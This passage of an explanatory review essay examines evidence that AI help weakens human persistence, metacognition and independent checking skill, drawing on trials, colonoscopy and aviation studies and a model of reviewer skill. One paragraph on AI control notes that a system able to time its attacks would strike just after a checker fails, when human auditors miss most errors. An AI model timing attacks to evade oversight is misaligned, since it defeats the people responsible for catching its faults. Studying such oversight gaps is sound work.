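Skipped problems counted as unsolved, but lower persistence doesn't seem to account for the whole six-point gap. On the problems they attempted, people who had had AI got about 79% right and the others about 83%, so the AI group was probably somewhat less accurate too. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation, separate from ability. But people who have had less practice have more reason to skip, so the AI group may have given up slightly more often because they had learned less.

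The third trial used reading comprehension, where a lack of practice is a less likely explanation because ten minutes of practice is unlikely to improve someone's reading much. People answered five questions about pairs of short texts, with or without AI, and then three more alone. Those who had used AI got 76% of the last three right and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for those who had not. The researchers also counted an answer as skipped if it came in under five seconds, which is too fast to have read the texts.

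This is the best evidence in the three trials that people put in less effort after the AI was removed. But the analysis covered only 168 people, and one group skipped about 20 answers in total while the other skipped two or three. The practice questions were also similar to the final ones, so people who worked alone may have learned how to handle that type of question.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

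At the end of the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The first group also skipped more problems than the second (13% compared with 5%).

People chose how to use the AI, so the results don't show that asking for answers caused the harm, although the earlier experiments on learning make this plausible. Those who wanted to finish quickly would both ask for answers and skip problems later. The groups had done about equally well on the first three problems, which shows that they could all do easy fractions but is little evidence of how willing they were to work at hard ones.

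The other 12%, who had the AI but didn't use it, solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the group without AI. Both groups had practised alone, so the way they practised can't explain the gap. Those who ignored the AI must have differed from the average participant to begin with, or have had better luck. Pre-existing differences could also account for the 11-point gap between hint-seekers and answer-seekers.

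### Lost persistence or a bad mood

Another objection applies to all three trials. Participants earned a fixed fee for 15 minutes' work, so they had little reason to persist when a useful tool disappeared partway through. Those who skipped a problem may have been annoyed, or the remaining problems may have seemed slow after a run of instant answers. Neither reaction would mean that they had become less able to persist.

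The fixed fee alone can't explain the results, because both groups received it. The removal of the AI wasn't a complete surprise either, because the instructions said it would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. In the second trial, the group without AI also had a sidebar and lost it at the same point. But that sidebar contained only worked solutions they had already seen, and losing those is much less annoying than losing an AI that solves the problems.

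Liu and colleagues partly agree with the objection. One of the two mechanisms they propose is that instant answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort feels excessive. They think this effect could compound, with each request making the next unaided problem feel harder. But people's expectations could also return to normal after an hour of ordinary work. The researchers tested people only in the minutes after removing the AI, so they can't tell which happens.

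The experiment by Maier and colleagues is a partial check, because it used the same kind of fraction problems and told people beforehand that the final test would be without AI. People who had practised with the assistant but without notes or special points answered 62% of the test questions correctly, compared with 65% for people who had practised alone. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment wasn't precise enough to rule out a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second trial. The assistant also gave answers less readily than the one in that trial. It offered guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer, and fewer than 40% of these people ever did. Any improvement on Liu and colleagues' result could therefore come from the warning or from the different assistant.

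A better test would change the task and remove the AI. If people used AI for fractions and then gave up sooner on word puzzles, lack of practice at fractions couldn't be the reason. Paying for correct answers would show whether they could persist when it mattered, and testing them again the next day would show whether a bad mood had passed. The existing trials are good evidence that people can do slightly worse immediately after losing an AI that gives answers. They are weaker evidence that people become less persistent, and they don't show that people lose the ability to persist.

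### Knowing how well one is doing

Monitoring one's own understanding is part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* that AI might lead people to stop this monitoring. They had 117 university students write an essay in English, their second language, and then spend an hour revising it. During the revision, one group could consult ChatGPT, another a human writing expert, and a third a set of automated checking tools, while a fourth had no support.

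The students with ChatGPT improved their essays most, but learned no more about the subject than the others. They reported about the same enjoyment and effort as the others. Yan and colleagues suggest that handing over planning and monitoring to AI can reduce people's motivation. That finding doesn't fit well with their suggestion, though a single hour may be too short to tell.

The evidence for laziness comes from the order in which students did things. Students with ChatGPT tended to go back and forth between the chatbot, their essay and checking their work, while those with a human expert more often returned to the reading and more often went from the instructions to checking their work. Fan and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that students with ChatGPT were leaving some of their thinking about the task to the chatbot.

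But the ChatGPT students didn't plan or monitor less often than students without support, and they looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often. The researchers inferred this from clicks and keystrokes, and counted time with the chatbot as a separate activity. If a student asked ChatGPT whether her second paragraph met the marking criteria, she was evaluating her work, but the logs would record only that she was using the chatbot. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no dedicated measure of metacognitive laziness. It might happen, but their experiment doesn't establish that it did.

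People seem to overestimate how well they perform with AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and had them consult ChatGPT on every one. On average, they got 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. Their confidence on individual problems was also a poor guide to whether they were right, averaging 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. People who knew more about AI tended to overestimate themselves slightly more. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern, even though the researchers paid people for judging their scores accurately.

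One explanation is that people can no longer judge their skill from their work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a beginner's essay used to read like one, but with AI it may read like an expert's. The weaker puzzle solvers who felt sure that they had found a strategy may have judged their own skill by work that AI had helped them do.

Still, misjudging a score achieved with AI is different from misjudging what one can do alone. Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how many of the 20 problems they would have solved without AI. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the task. This was probably too high, since a large group who had done the same problems without AI averaged 9.5. But any overconfidence people had about their own ability was there before they started, and doing the problems with ChatGPT didn't make it worse.

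Maier and colleagues asked about unaided ability more directly, by having people predict after practice how many of the six questions on the coming test they would get right without AI. Those who had practised with the assistant predicted their scores no less accurately than those who had practised alone. By contrast, the students in Turkey who practised with an unrestricted chatbot didn't realise they had done worse in the exam. The assistant in the fractions experiment gave fewer answers, so its users may have had a better idea of what they could do. Whether AI distorts people's view of their own ability may depend on how much of the work they still do.

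### Testing self-regulation weeks later

None of these experiments measured self-regulation on a new task weeks after people had used AI. Liu and colleagues, Maier and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all finished within one session, and Fan and colleagues gave their last test within a day. The chess researchers waited some weeks, but they tested chess skill. The experiments on training students to ask for help came closest, because they measured later whether good habits had lasted. But they compared students with and without the training, so they can't show the effect of access to help.

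Liu and colleagues expect long use of AI to cause wider harm, because people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. The short trials can't rule this out, but effects that appear within ten minutes can disappear quickly, and they don't simply add up over a year. How much students gamed the system depended more on the lesson than on the student, which suggests that bad habits with one tool may not carry over to other work.

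A company could test the claim on engineers by giving the button to a random half of its reviewers for six months. It could then ask all of them to review an unfamiliar kind of code, such as encryption, without AI but with a colleague available to answer questions. The useful measurements would be how long they worked before giving up, whether they asked the colleague when they were stuck, and how accurately they identified the parts of the code they hadn't understood. Counting the faults they found would not be enough, because an engineer who regulates her work well can still miss a fault if she doesn't know enough about encryption.

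## Independent checking skill and how it is lost at work

A reviewer could keep good working habits through years of AI help and still forget how to find a particular kind of error. Independent checking skill, the ability to detect a given kind of error without the AI checker, therefore needs to be measured separately from working habits. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) study nearly the same ability, which they call verification capacity. They recommend that an organisation first specify the error, then work out what evidence people would still have if the checker stopped working.

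For the payments engineer, the error might be a repeated request that can charge a customer twice. Without the second AI, she would still have the code, the test results and the bank's documentation.

### Three ways to miss the same fault

If the engineer approves a change that charges customers twice, deskilling is one possible reason. She used to ask what happens when the bank's response gets lost, but after years of reading the second AI's comments, she no longer thinks to ask.

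Another possible reason is automation bias, meaning that she could have found the fault herself but accepted the second AI's approval of the change. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another experiment, wrong AI advice misled even doctors who had training in AI. All these people had the AI's output in front of them, so the results don't show what they could do without it.

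Or she may not have followed what was going on. Suppose an AI agent has been working on the payment system for three hours while she approves its steps. Early on, it removed the identifier that let the bank recognise a repeated request. Now it adds code that sends a charge again after two seconds. The new code is dangerous only because of the earlier step, which she has forgotten or never took in. She lacks situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening in the system she is responsible for.

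A company could tell these problems apart by planting the same kind of fault in many otherwise sound changes and having her review them under three conditions. In the first, she reviews a self-contained change with plenty of time but no AI. In the second, she reviews a similar change that the second AI has wrongly approved. In the third, she supervises an agent for an hour and then must immediately judge its next change without AI, and the fault in that change depends on something the agent did earlier.

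| Problem | Self-contained change, no AI | Self-contained change that the AI wrongly approves | Change in the middle of an agent's work, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Misses the fault | Misses the fault | Misses the fault |
| Automation bias | Finds the fault | Misses the fault | Finds the fault |
| Not having followed | Finds the fault | Finds the fault | Misses the fault |

Real results would be less clear, because she would find some faults and miss others in every condition and may have more than one of these problems.

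Even a low score in every condition wouldn't prove she can't find the fault, because she may have stopped trying. The company could repeat the first condition after telling her that some of the changes contain faults, without saying what kind, and pay her for each one she finds. If her score recovers, she has lost the habit of looking closely, which is probably easier to restore than a skill.

### The irony of automation

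The worry that automation weakens the people who supervise it long predates modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Gan and Gan summarise it, automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions. Someone who adjusts a furnace by hand every day learns how it behaves when it is about to overheat. Once a machine makes the adjustments, she takes over only when the machine can't control the furnace. The job is hardest then, and she has had little recent practice and may not know how the furnace got into that state.

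In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues applied this argument to AI agents, claiming that oversight degrades the overseer. On their account, people who use automation get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning what they read, so they get worse at both. They also lose track of what agents are doing, because agents produce plans, actions and reasoning faster than anyone can review them. Approving an agent's requests then becomes routine. The harm could also spread to the agents if developers train them on people's approvals, because careless approvals would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

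This thesis covers all three ways of missing a fault, but much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite doesn't measure whether people can find errors. One study recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that it had only 54 participants and that other researchers have since published criticisms of its analysis. Another study found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking, but people who find critical thinking hard may be more likely to use AI. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who use AI and found risky shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, but the interviews don't show how well those developers could check code without AI.

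Other experiments that Mitchell and colleagues cite do measure checking. They count how often people accept wrong AI recommendations, which is a measure of automation bias. Of the studies they cite on loss of skill, a colonoscopy study comes closest to measuring independent checking skill, because doctors had to find growths without AI both before and after it was introduced. But these doctors were examining patients with an AI's help on some days, not supervising an agent. An overseer spends much of her day checking, so overseeing might preserve some of the skill it requires.

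### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any she finds. A common measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system in late 2021 that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The clinics still did many examinations without AI because they were in a trial in which the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers left out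 the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Allowing for sampling error, this fall of six percentage points could be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The rate fell at all four clinics.

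But the study had no comparison clinics without AI over the same winter, so another change at the time could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Including the days with AI, the clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, but the study had no record of how long they spent looking.

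The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, they didn't know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of the patients, and that reason can affect how likely a patient is to have an adenoma.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had any AI, though the difference could be chance. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about eight percentage points on average. We would expect a low rate even with AI if the patients had fewer adenomas, but also if the doctors had lost skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss, so we can't tell from these days whether they had lost skill.

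The rate fell most, from 39.7% to 27.6%, at the clinic where it started highest. Ordinary results tend to follow unusually good ones, which may explain the size of that drop but doesn't easily explain why the rate fell at every clinic.

The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate before the AI was introduced (0.062 per examination) and afterwards (0.063). Margondai and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study couldn't rule out a fall of almost half in that rate.

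### Lost skill or lost attention

If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may still have had the skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had practised for decades, especially since they did almost half of their examinations in the second period without AI. Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. Automation bias in the strict sense can't explain the fall, because the AI was off and gave the doctors no advice to accept.

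Their explanation is that relying on AI makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. This describes a change in effort and attention more than a loss of ability. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when they had AI. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen may search less actively when they work without it.

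Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offered a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the colon or deciding what to do about a growth. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if institutions let people lose skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

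Budzyń and two co-authors replied to this and other letters, writing that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that better trials would have to determine whether the effect was real.

### Looking for the same effect elsewhere

Two other colonoscopy studies found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The team measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which they could count without waiting for laboratory results.

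The six doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. But some of these seven did only a few examinations in the last period, and after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each one, the group's rate was about the same as before AI. The less experienced doctors therefore seem neither to have learned from the AI nor to have lost skill. However, their patients were older in the last period, and so more likely to have polyps, which could hide a small loss.

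The margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. A decline in finding very small polyps wouldn't show up in this measure.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result might be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any deskilling among the Norwegians could have worn off. The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is some evidence against this. Okumura and colleagues studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, comparing 2,356 examinations that used AI with 2,356 similar ones that did not over three years. Detection without AI did not decline,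 although the centre was using AI throughout, and doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. But doctors tend to get better with experience, and three years of improvement could hide some loss of skill.

Of the three studies, only the Polish one found a decline. It was also by far the shortest, and it coincided with a large change in the clinics' workload.

### What pilots keep and lose

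Airline pilots have long worked with automation, and Casner and colleagues (2014) tested how well they retain the skills for flying by hand. According to Gan and Gan, pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Margondai and colleagues list the affected abilities as situation awareness, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

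The abilities needed for code review are much more like these than like steering an aircraft. When the engineer asks what happens if the bank's answer gets lost, she is diagnosing a possible failure. Gan and Gan also cite a 1998 review of research on skill retention, which found that people lose unused cognitive skills faster than unused physical ones.

But as in the colonoscopy study, some of the pilots' cognitive problems may have come from inattention rather than lost skill. Margondai and colleagues add that automation made pilots' minds wander more. A pilot whose mind wanders can lose track of where the aircraft is, even if she could track it when paying attention.

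Manual skills may last better than cognitive ones, but Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that they still depend on recent practice. According to Gan and Gan, the study tested how well 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand, which means following an exact path down to the runway. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

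This is a warning for an engineer who is relying on her fifteen years' experience. But pilots with more recent practice may have differed from the rest in other ways, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Gan and Gan acknowledge that neither the aviation nor the colonoscopy evidence isolates the effect of reduced practice on later skill.

### Help that arrives without asking

In most of these cases, the automation ran continuously, so people didn't have to ask for each piece of help. In Poland, the AI switched on automatically and marked suspected growths during the examination. In Norway, doctors had to turn it on, but the researchers advised them to start it at the beginning of the main inspection and keep it on throughout. An autopilot also normally keeps flying until the pilot takes over.

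The professional evidence is therefore more informative about reduced practice than about letting people choose when to get help. The AI that may have caused the decline in Poland had no help button. A button might do less harm than an always-on system, because the engineer gets full practice whenever she doesn't press it. But it might do more harm if it gives her a verdict, because the colonoscopy AI only marked a place on the screen for the doctor to examine and judge. None of these studies compared a help button with an always-on system.

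### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Reviewers' skill can decline even if nobody is lazy or short-sighted. Gan and Gan show this with a model of an organisation that can pay for practice and training, and that knows skill fades without them. The organisation also has an automated checker that sometimes stops working. When the checker is working, people find some of the errors it misses, but a better checker leaves them fewer to find. The organisation then benefits less from keeping people skilled, so it pays for less practice.

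The model uses signal detection theory, which assumes that each piece of work looks more or less suspicious to the person checking it. Faulty work looks more suspicious on average, but some sound work looks more suspicious than some faulty work. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell faulty work from sound work, while one with a d′ of 4 rarely confuses them. In the illustration, reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work.

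Gan and Gan assume that people and the checker provide independent evidence, which adds up in this way:

d′² = B + K + C

B is what people can detect without special training, K is what their skill adds and C is what the checker adds. In the illustration, B is 0.25, and C is 2.25 for the weakest checker, 16 for the strongest and 0 when the checker isn't working.

With the weakest checker, a skill level of K = 5.12 raises detection from 47% to 87%. With the strongest, it adds less than one percentage point, because that checker already catches about 99% of errors. When either checker stops working, the same skill raises detection from 13% to 75%. An organisation with an excellent checker would therefore be paying for a skill that it rarely uses but that is badly needed when the checker fails.

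The table shows what Gan and Gan's organisation does with each of three checkers after a long spell in which the checker has worked.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill (K) | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
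| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are illustrative and come from a simulation. Gan and Gan chose its inputs, including how fast skill fades and how much training costs, and a real organisation could differ greatly.

Giving up practice isn't necessarily a mistake. In the simulation, the checker is not working about a fifth of the time, but the organisation with the strongest checker misses only 8.8% of errors in the long run, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. That organisation does well partly because it starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails.

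This organisation bears all the harm from the errors it misses. An organisation has less reason to pay for practice if customers or the public bear most of that harm. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps less skill, so it detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails.

The long-run average also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. Gan and Gan point out that this could be badly wrong in AI control, a field that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Some control methods use a trusted AI to choose suspicious outputs for people to audit, and assume that an audit reveals any attack. When the strongest checker first fails, people miss 78.5% of errors, and a system that could time its attacks would attack then.

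The model's main result depends on the assumption that a better checker makes skill less useful. Some tools make skill more useful, because only an expert can interpret their warnings, so an organisation with such a tool might keep more skill. The model also assumes that people know when the checker has failed. If the second AI starts missing double charges without any sign of trouble, the engineer has no reason to look harder.

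### Sensitivity and false alarms

The 21.5% figure depends on how readily people flag work as well as how skilled they are. Gan and Gan calculate sensitivity like this:

d′ = z(share of faulty work flagged) − z(share of sound work flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, −0.789 for 21.5% and −1.645 for 5%. If reviewers detect 21.5% of faults and flag 5% of sound work, their sensitivity is −0.789 − (−1.645), or about 0.86. Reviewers who detect 75.0% of faults and also flag 5% of sound work have a sensitivity of about 2.32.

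Now suppose the less sensitive reviewers become more cautious and flag 20% of sound work, for which z is −0.842. Their sensitivity is still about 0.86, so z for the faults they detect is 0.856 − 0.842 = 0.014, which means they detect 50.6% of faults.

The reviewers' detection rate has more than doubled, but they are no better at telling faulty work from sound work. If they review ten faulty changes and 1,000 sound ones, they catch about five faults instead of two, but they also hold up 200 sound changes instead of 50. That may be acceptable for a day while the company repairs its checker, but a month of such delays could be very expensive.

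An unaided test has to count false alarms as well as the faults found. An engineer who finds fewer faults than she did last year may be less able to recognise them, or she may have become less suspicious. The adenoma detection rate can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it reflects only what doctors find, and nobody knows how many adenomas their patients had.

The test also has to be long. With 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, the d′ measured for a reviewer of middling skill in the illustration has a margin of error of about ±0.5. A test of that length can distinguish 0.86 from 2.32, but a company using it could easily miss a decline of 0.3 over a year.

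## Where professional reviewers differ from students

Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge that the effect of on-demand help is a fundamental question for employee training as well as student learning. But the chess players were still learning the game, could trust the moves the button gave them, and were training to improve. The payments engineer already knows her trade, may get a wrong verdict from the second AI, and reviews code to keep faults from reaching customers. Premise 4, that what holds for students holds for professional reviewers, depends on how much these differences matter.

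### Keeping a skill and acquiring one

The chess students with the best-move button learned less than they could have, but they still improved by 30%. The engineer already knows to ask what happens when the bank's answer gets lost, and she probably needs less practice to keep that skill than she needed to learn it.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that skill runs from 0 to 100. Each month, practice closes a share g of the gap between a person's skill and 100, and she forgets a share f of the skill she has. Her skill then changes each month by

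g × (100 − skill) − f × skill

It settles at 100 × g / (g + f), where gains and losses cancel out.

If g is 20% and f is 2%, a complete beginner gains 20 points in her first month, while an expert stays at about 91. If AI takes over half of the practice, g falls to 10%. The beginner then gains only 10 points in her first month, while the expert loses about one point that month and eventually settles at about 83. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the practice, g falls to 2% and the expert eventually drops to 50.

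Because the professionals' loss is smaller and slower, an experiment that easily detects the harm to students could miss the harm to professionals. On these numbers, an expert can also give up much of her practice, though not nearly all of it, with little loss. But in the model, all practice is equally useful. If the engineer presses the button only on difficult changes, she may lose most of the value of her practice by giving up a tenth of it.

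### Beginners with years of experience

Professionals also become beginners again whenever they meet something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week. More than half had been coding for seven years or longer, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as doing other work while waiting for a reply.

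Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with the Trio library. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, that had access to their code and could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas, but not writing code, because programmers can easily correct syntax errors with a web search or an AI.

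People given AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. AI didn't clearly save time. People with it took about 23 minutes and people without it took about 25, a difference that could be due to chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program.

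People without AI did better on average at every level of experience. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, which are the closest to code review. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors while programming and had to fix them on their own.

They also watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted most of them into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
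|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

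The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The first half of the users therefore account for the whole average loss. However, the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able. The third row is the most worrying for reviewers because those people kept asking the AI whether their code was right, and the engineer's button serves the same purpose. But they may have asked because they were lost.

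Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as possible, paid them a flat fee and gave them the quiz straight afterwards. A professional who expects to work with a library for years has more reason to learn it. On the other hand, some participants spent several minutes deciding what to ask, which probably taught them something. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which require less of this thinking.

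Experience didn't stop everyone from using AI against instructions, either. In the first pilot study, which used another recruitment site, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings.

How well premise 4 applies to a reviewer therefore depends partly on how much of her material is new. If her company starts using Trio, the engineer can still ask what happens when no answer comes. But she won't know what Trio does with a half-finished payment when another task fails, and if she always relies on the second AI for that, she may never learn it.

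### Juniors who may never acquire the skill

A junior reviewer is a beginner at nearly every part of the job. In interviews reported in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior software developers said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading, researching and trial and error. One said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced" as someone who grew up without AI. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or which library to choose, but only about matters such as business rules and the overall design.

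These are impressions rather than measurements, and every generation of programmers has probably been told that it skipped the fundamentals. The juniors may also be using their seniors' time better. But if they are right about their own learning, a company could easily overlook the problem. Tracking each reviewer's unaided score would reveal deskilling, but it would miss people who never acquired the skill, because their scores would not fall. To detect the problem, the company would have to compare this year's juniors with those it hired before it had AI, at the same point in their careers.

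### Whether experts ask more selectively

Even if experts have something to lose, they might not protect it by asking only when they need to. Strong players in the chess experiment overused the button as well, although the stronger solvers in the first puzzle experiment asked less often than the weaker ones and worked alone for longer first. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, Hamsa Bastani says that people commonly expect high performers to regulate themselves, but that skill alone didn't ensure it. The chess players knew the button was bad for them, and one said it wouldn't win games against people later.

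Price may explain much of the difference. Puzzle solvers had to pay for help and asked for it more often when it was cheaper, whereas chess players had free, unlimited help. Time may matter too, because the chess players' requests built up over weeks, while the puzzle solvers had access for only 20 minutes.

Experts also had more to gain from the chess AI than from the puzzle AI. A strong puzzle solver could get full marks without help, so asking for it mostly just saved her time. A strong chess player still faced positions where the program would find a better move than she could, so she still had reason to ask.

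Like the chess players, a reviewer can usually use her button for free and may have it for years. But many of the changes she reviews are routine, and she may be better than the second AI at finding faults in payment code, which makes her more like the strong puzzle solvers. If she is better, her position will become more like the chess players' as the second AI improves.

Another experiment suggests that strong students can benefit from on-demand access to the right kind of help. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), 266 physics students took part in a five-week test of on-demand AI feedback. High achievers who had it improved their scores by 0.38 standard deviations. In a separate experiment with 121 students, the researchers required students to use the system. High achievers got no clear benefit, and their self-regulation fell by 0.48 standard deviations. The two experiments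 had different students, so they don't directly compare optional with compulsory use, but the results are the opposite of what we would expect if on-demand help were always more harmful.

This may be an example of expertise reversal, since strong students may not have needed the compulsory help. For a reviewer, unneeded advice is more likely to waste attention than to impair learning. If the second AI makes five comments on each change that repeat what the engineer already knows, and she takes a minute to dismiss each one, she loses an hour over 12 changes. She also has less patience left for the fault that the AI didn't mention. If she has to press a button to get advice, she can avoid this by not asking.

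Experts don't necessarily work better with AI, even when they want its advice. Chen (2026), in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, describes an experiment on educational decisions in which expertise made collaboration with AI less effective. But experts may be harder to mislead. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three similar stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. People who rated their own investment expertise lower seemed more easily swayed, though the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

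The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on a feeling of distrust. When the AI fitted its arguments to a person's background and values, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't. They knew it had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as more correct or trustworthy.

### Asking for advice or having it shown

Tutoring researchers often compare a help button with a condition that offers less help. Researchers who study AI advice on decisions often compare a help button with advice that appears automatically, so in their experiments the people with the button get less help.

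The best-known example is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the right ingredient. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others got one of three designs meant to make them think first:

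- they had to click a button to see the suggestion;
- they had to make their own choice, which they could then change;
- they had to wait 30 seconds.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Ask, choose first or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Identified the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

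When the AI was wrong, the three designs prevented some of the harm, but people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs didn't improve overall accuracy, presumably because people rejected some good advice along with the bad.

This experiment is limited evidence that on-demand advice reduces overreliance, though researchers sometimes cite it for that. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported the result for the three designs together, with no separate figure for the button. They found no significant differences among the three, but each person saw only three wrong suggestions with any one design, so the experiment could have missed a large difference. They had expected the button to be only a mild prompt to think. The experiment measured automation bias and didn't test what people could do afterwards without AI.

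A later set of experiments is closer to the engineer's job, because people judged one AI's output with the help of a second opinion. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people decided whether film reviews were positive or negative after seeing an AI's verdict. In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, some participants always saw a second opinion as well. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts but also rejected more of its correct ones, so their accuracy didn't clearly change. It made no difference whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

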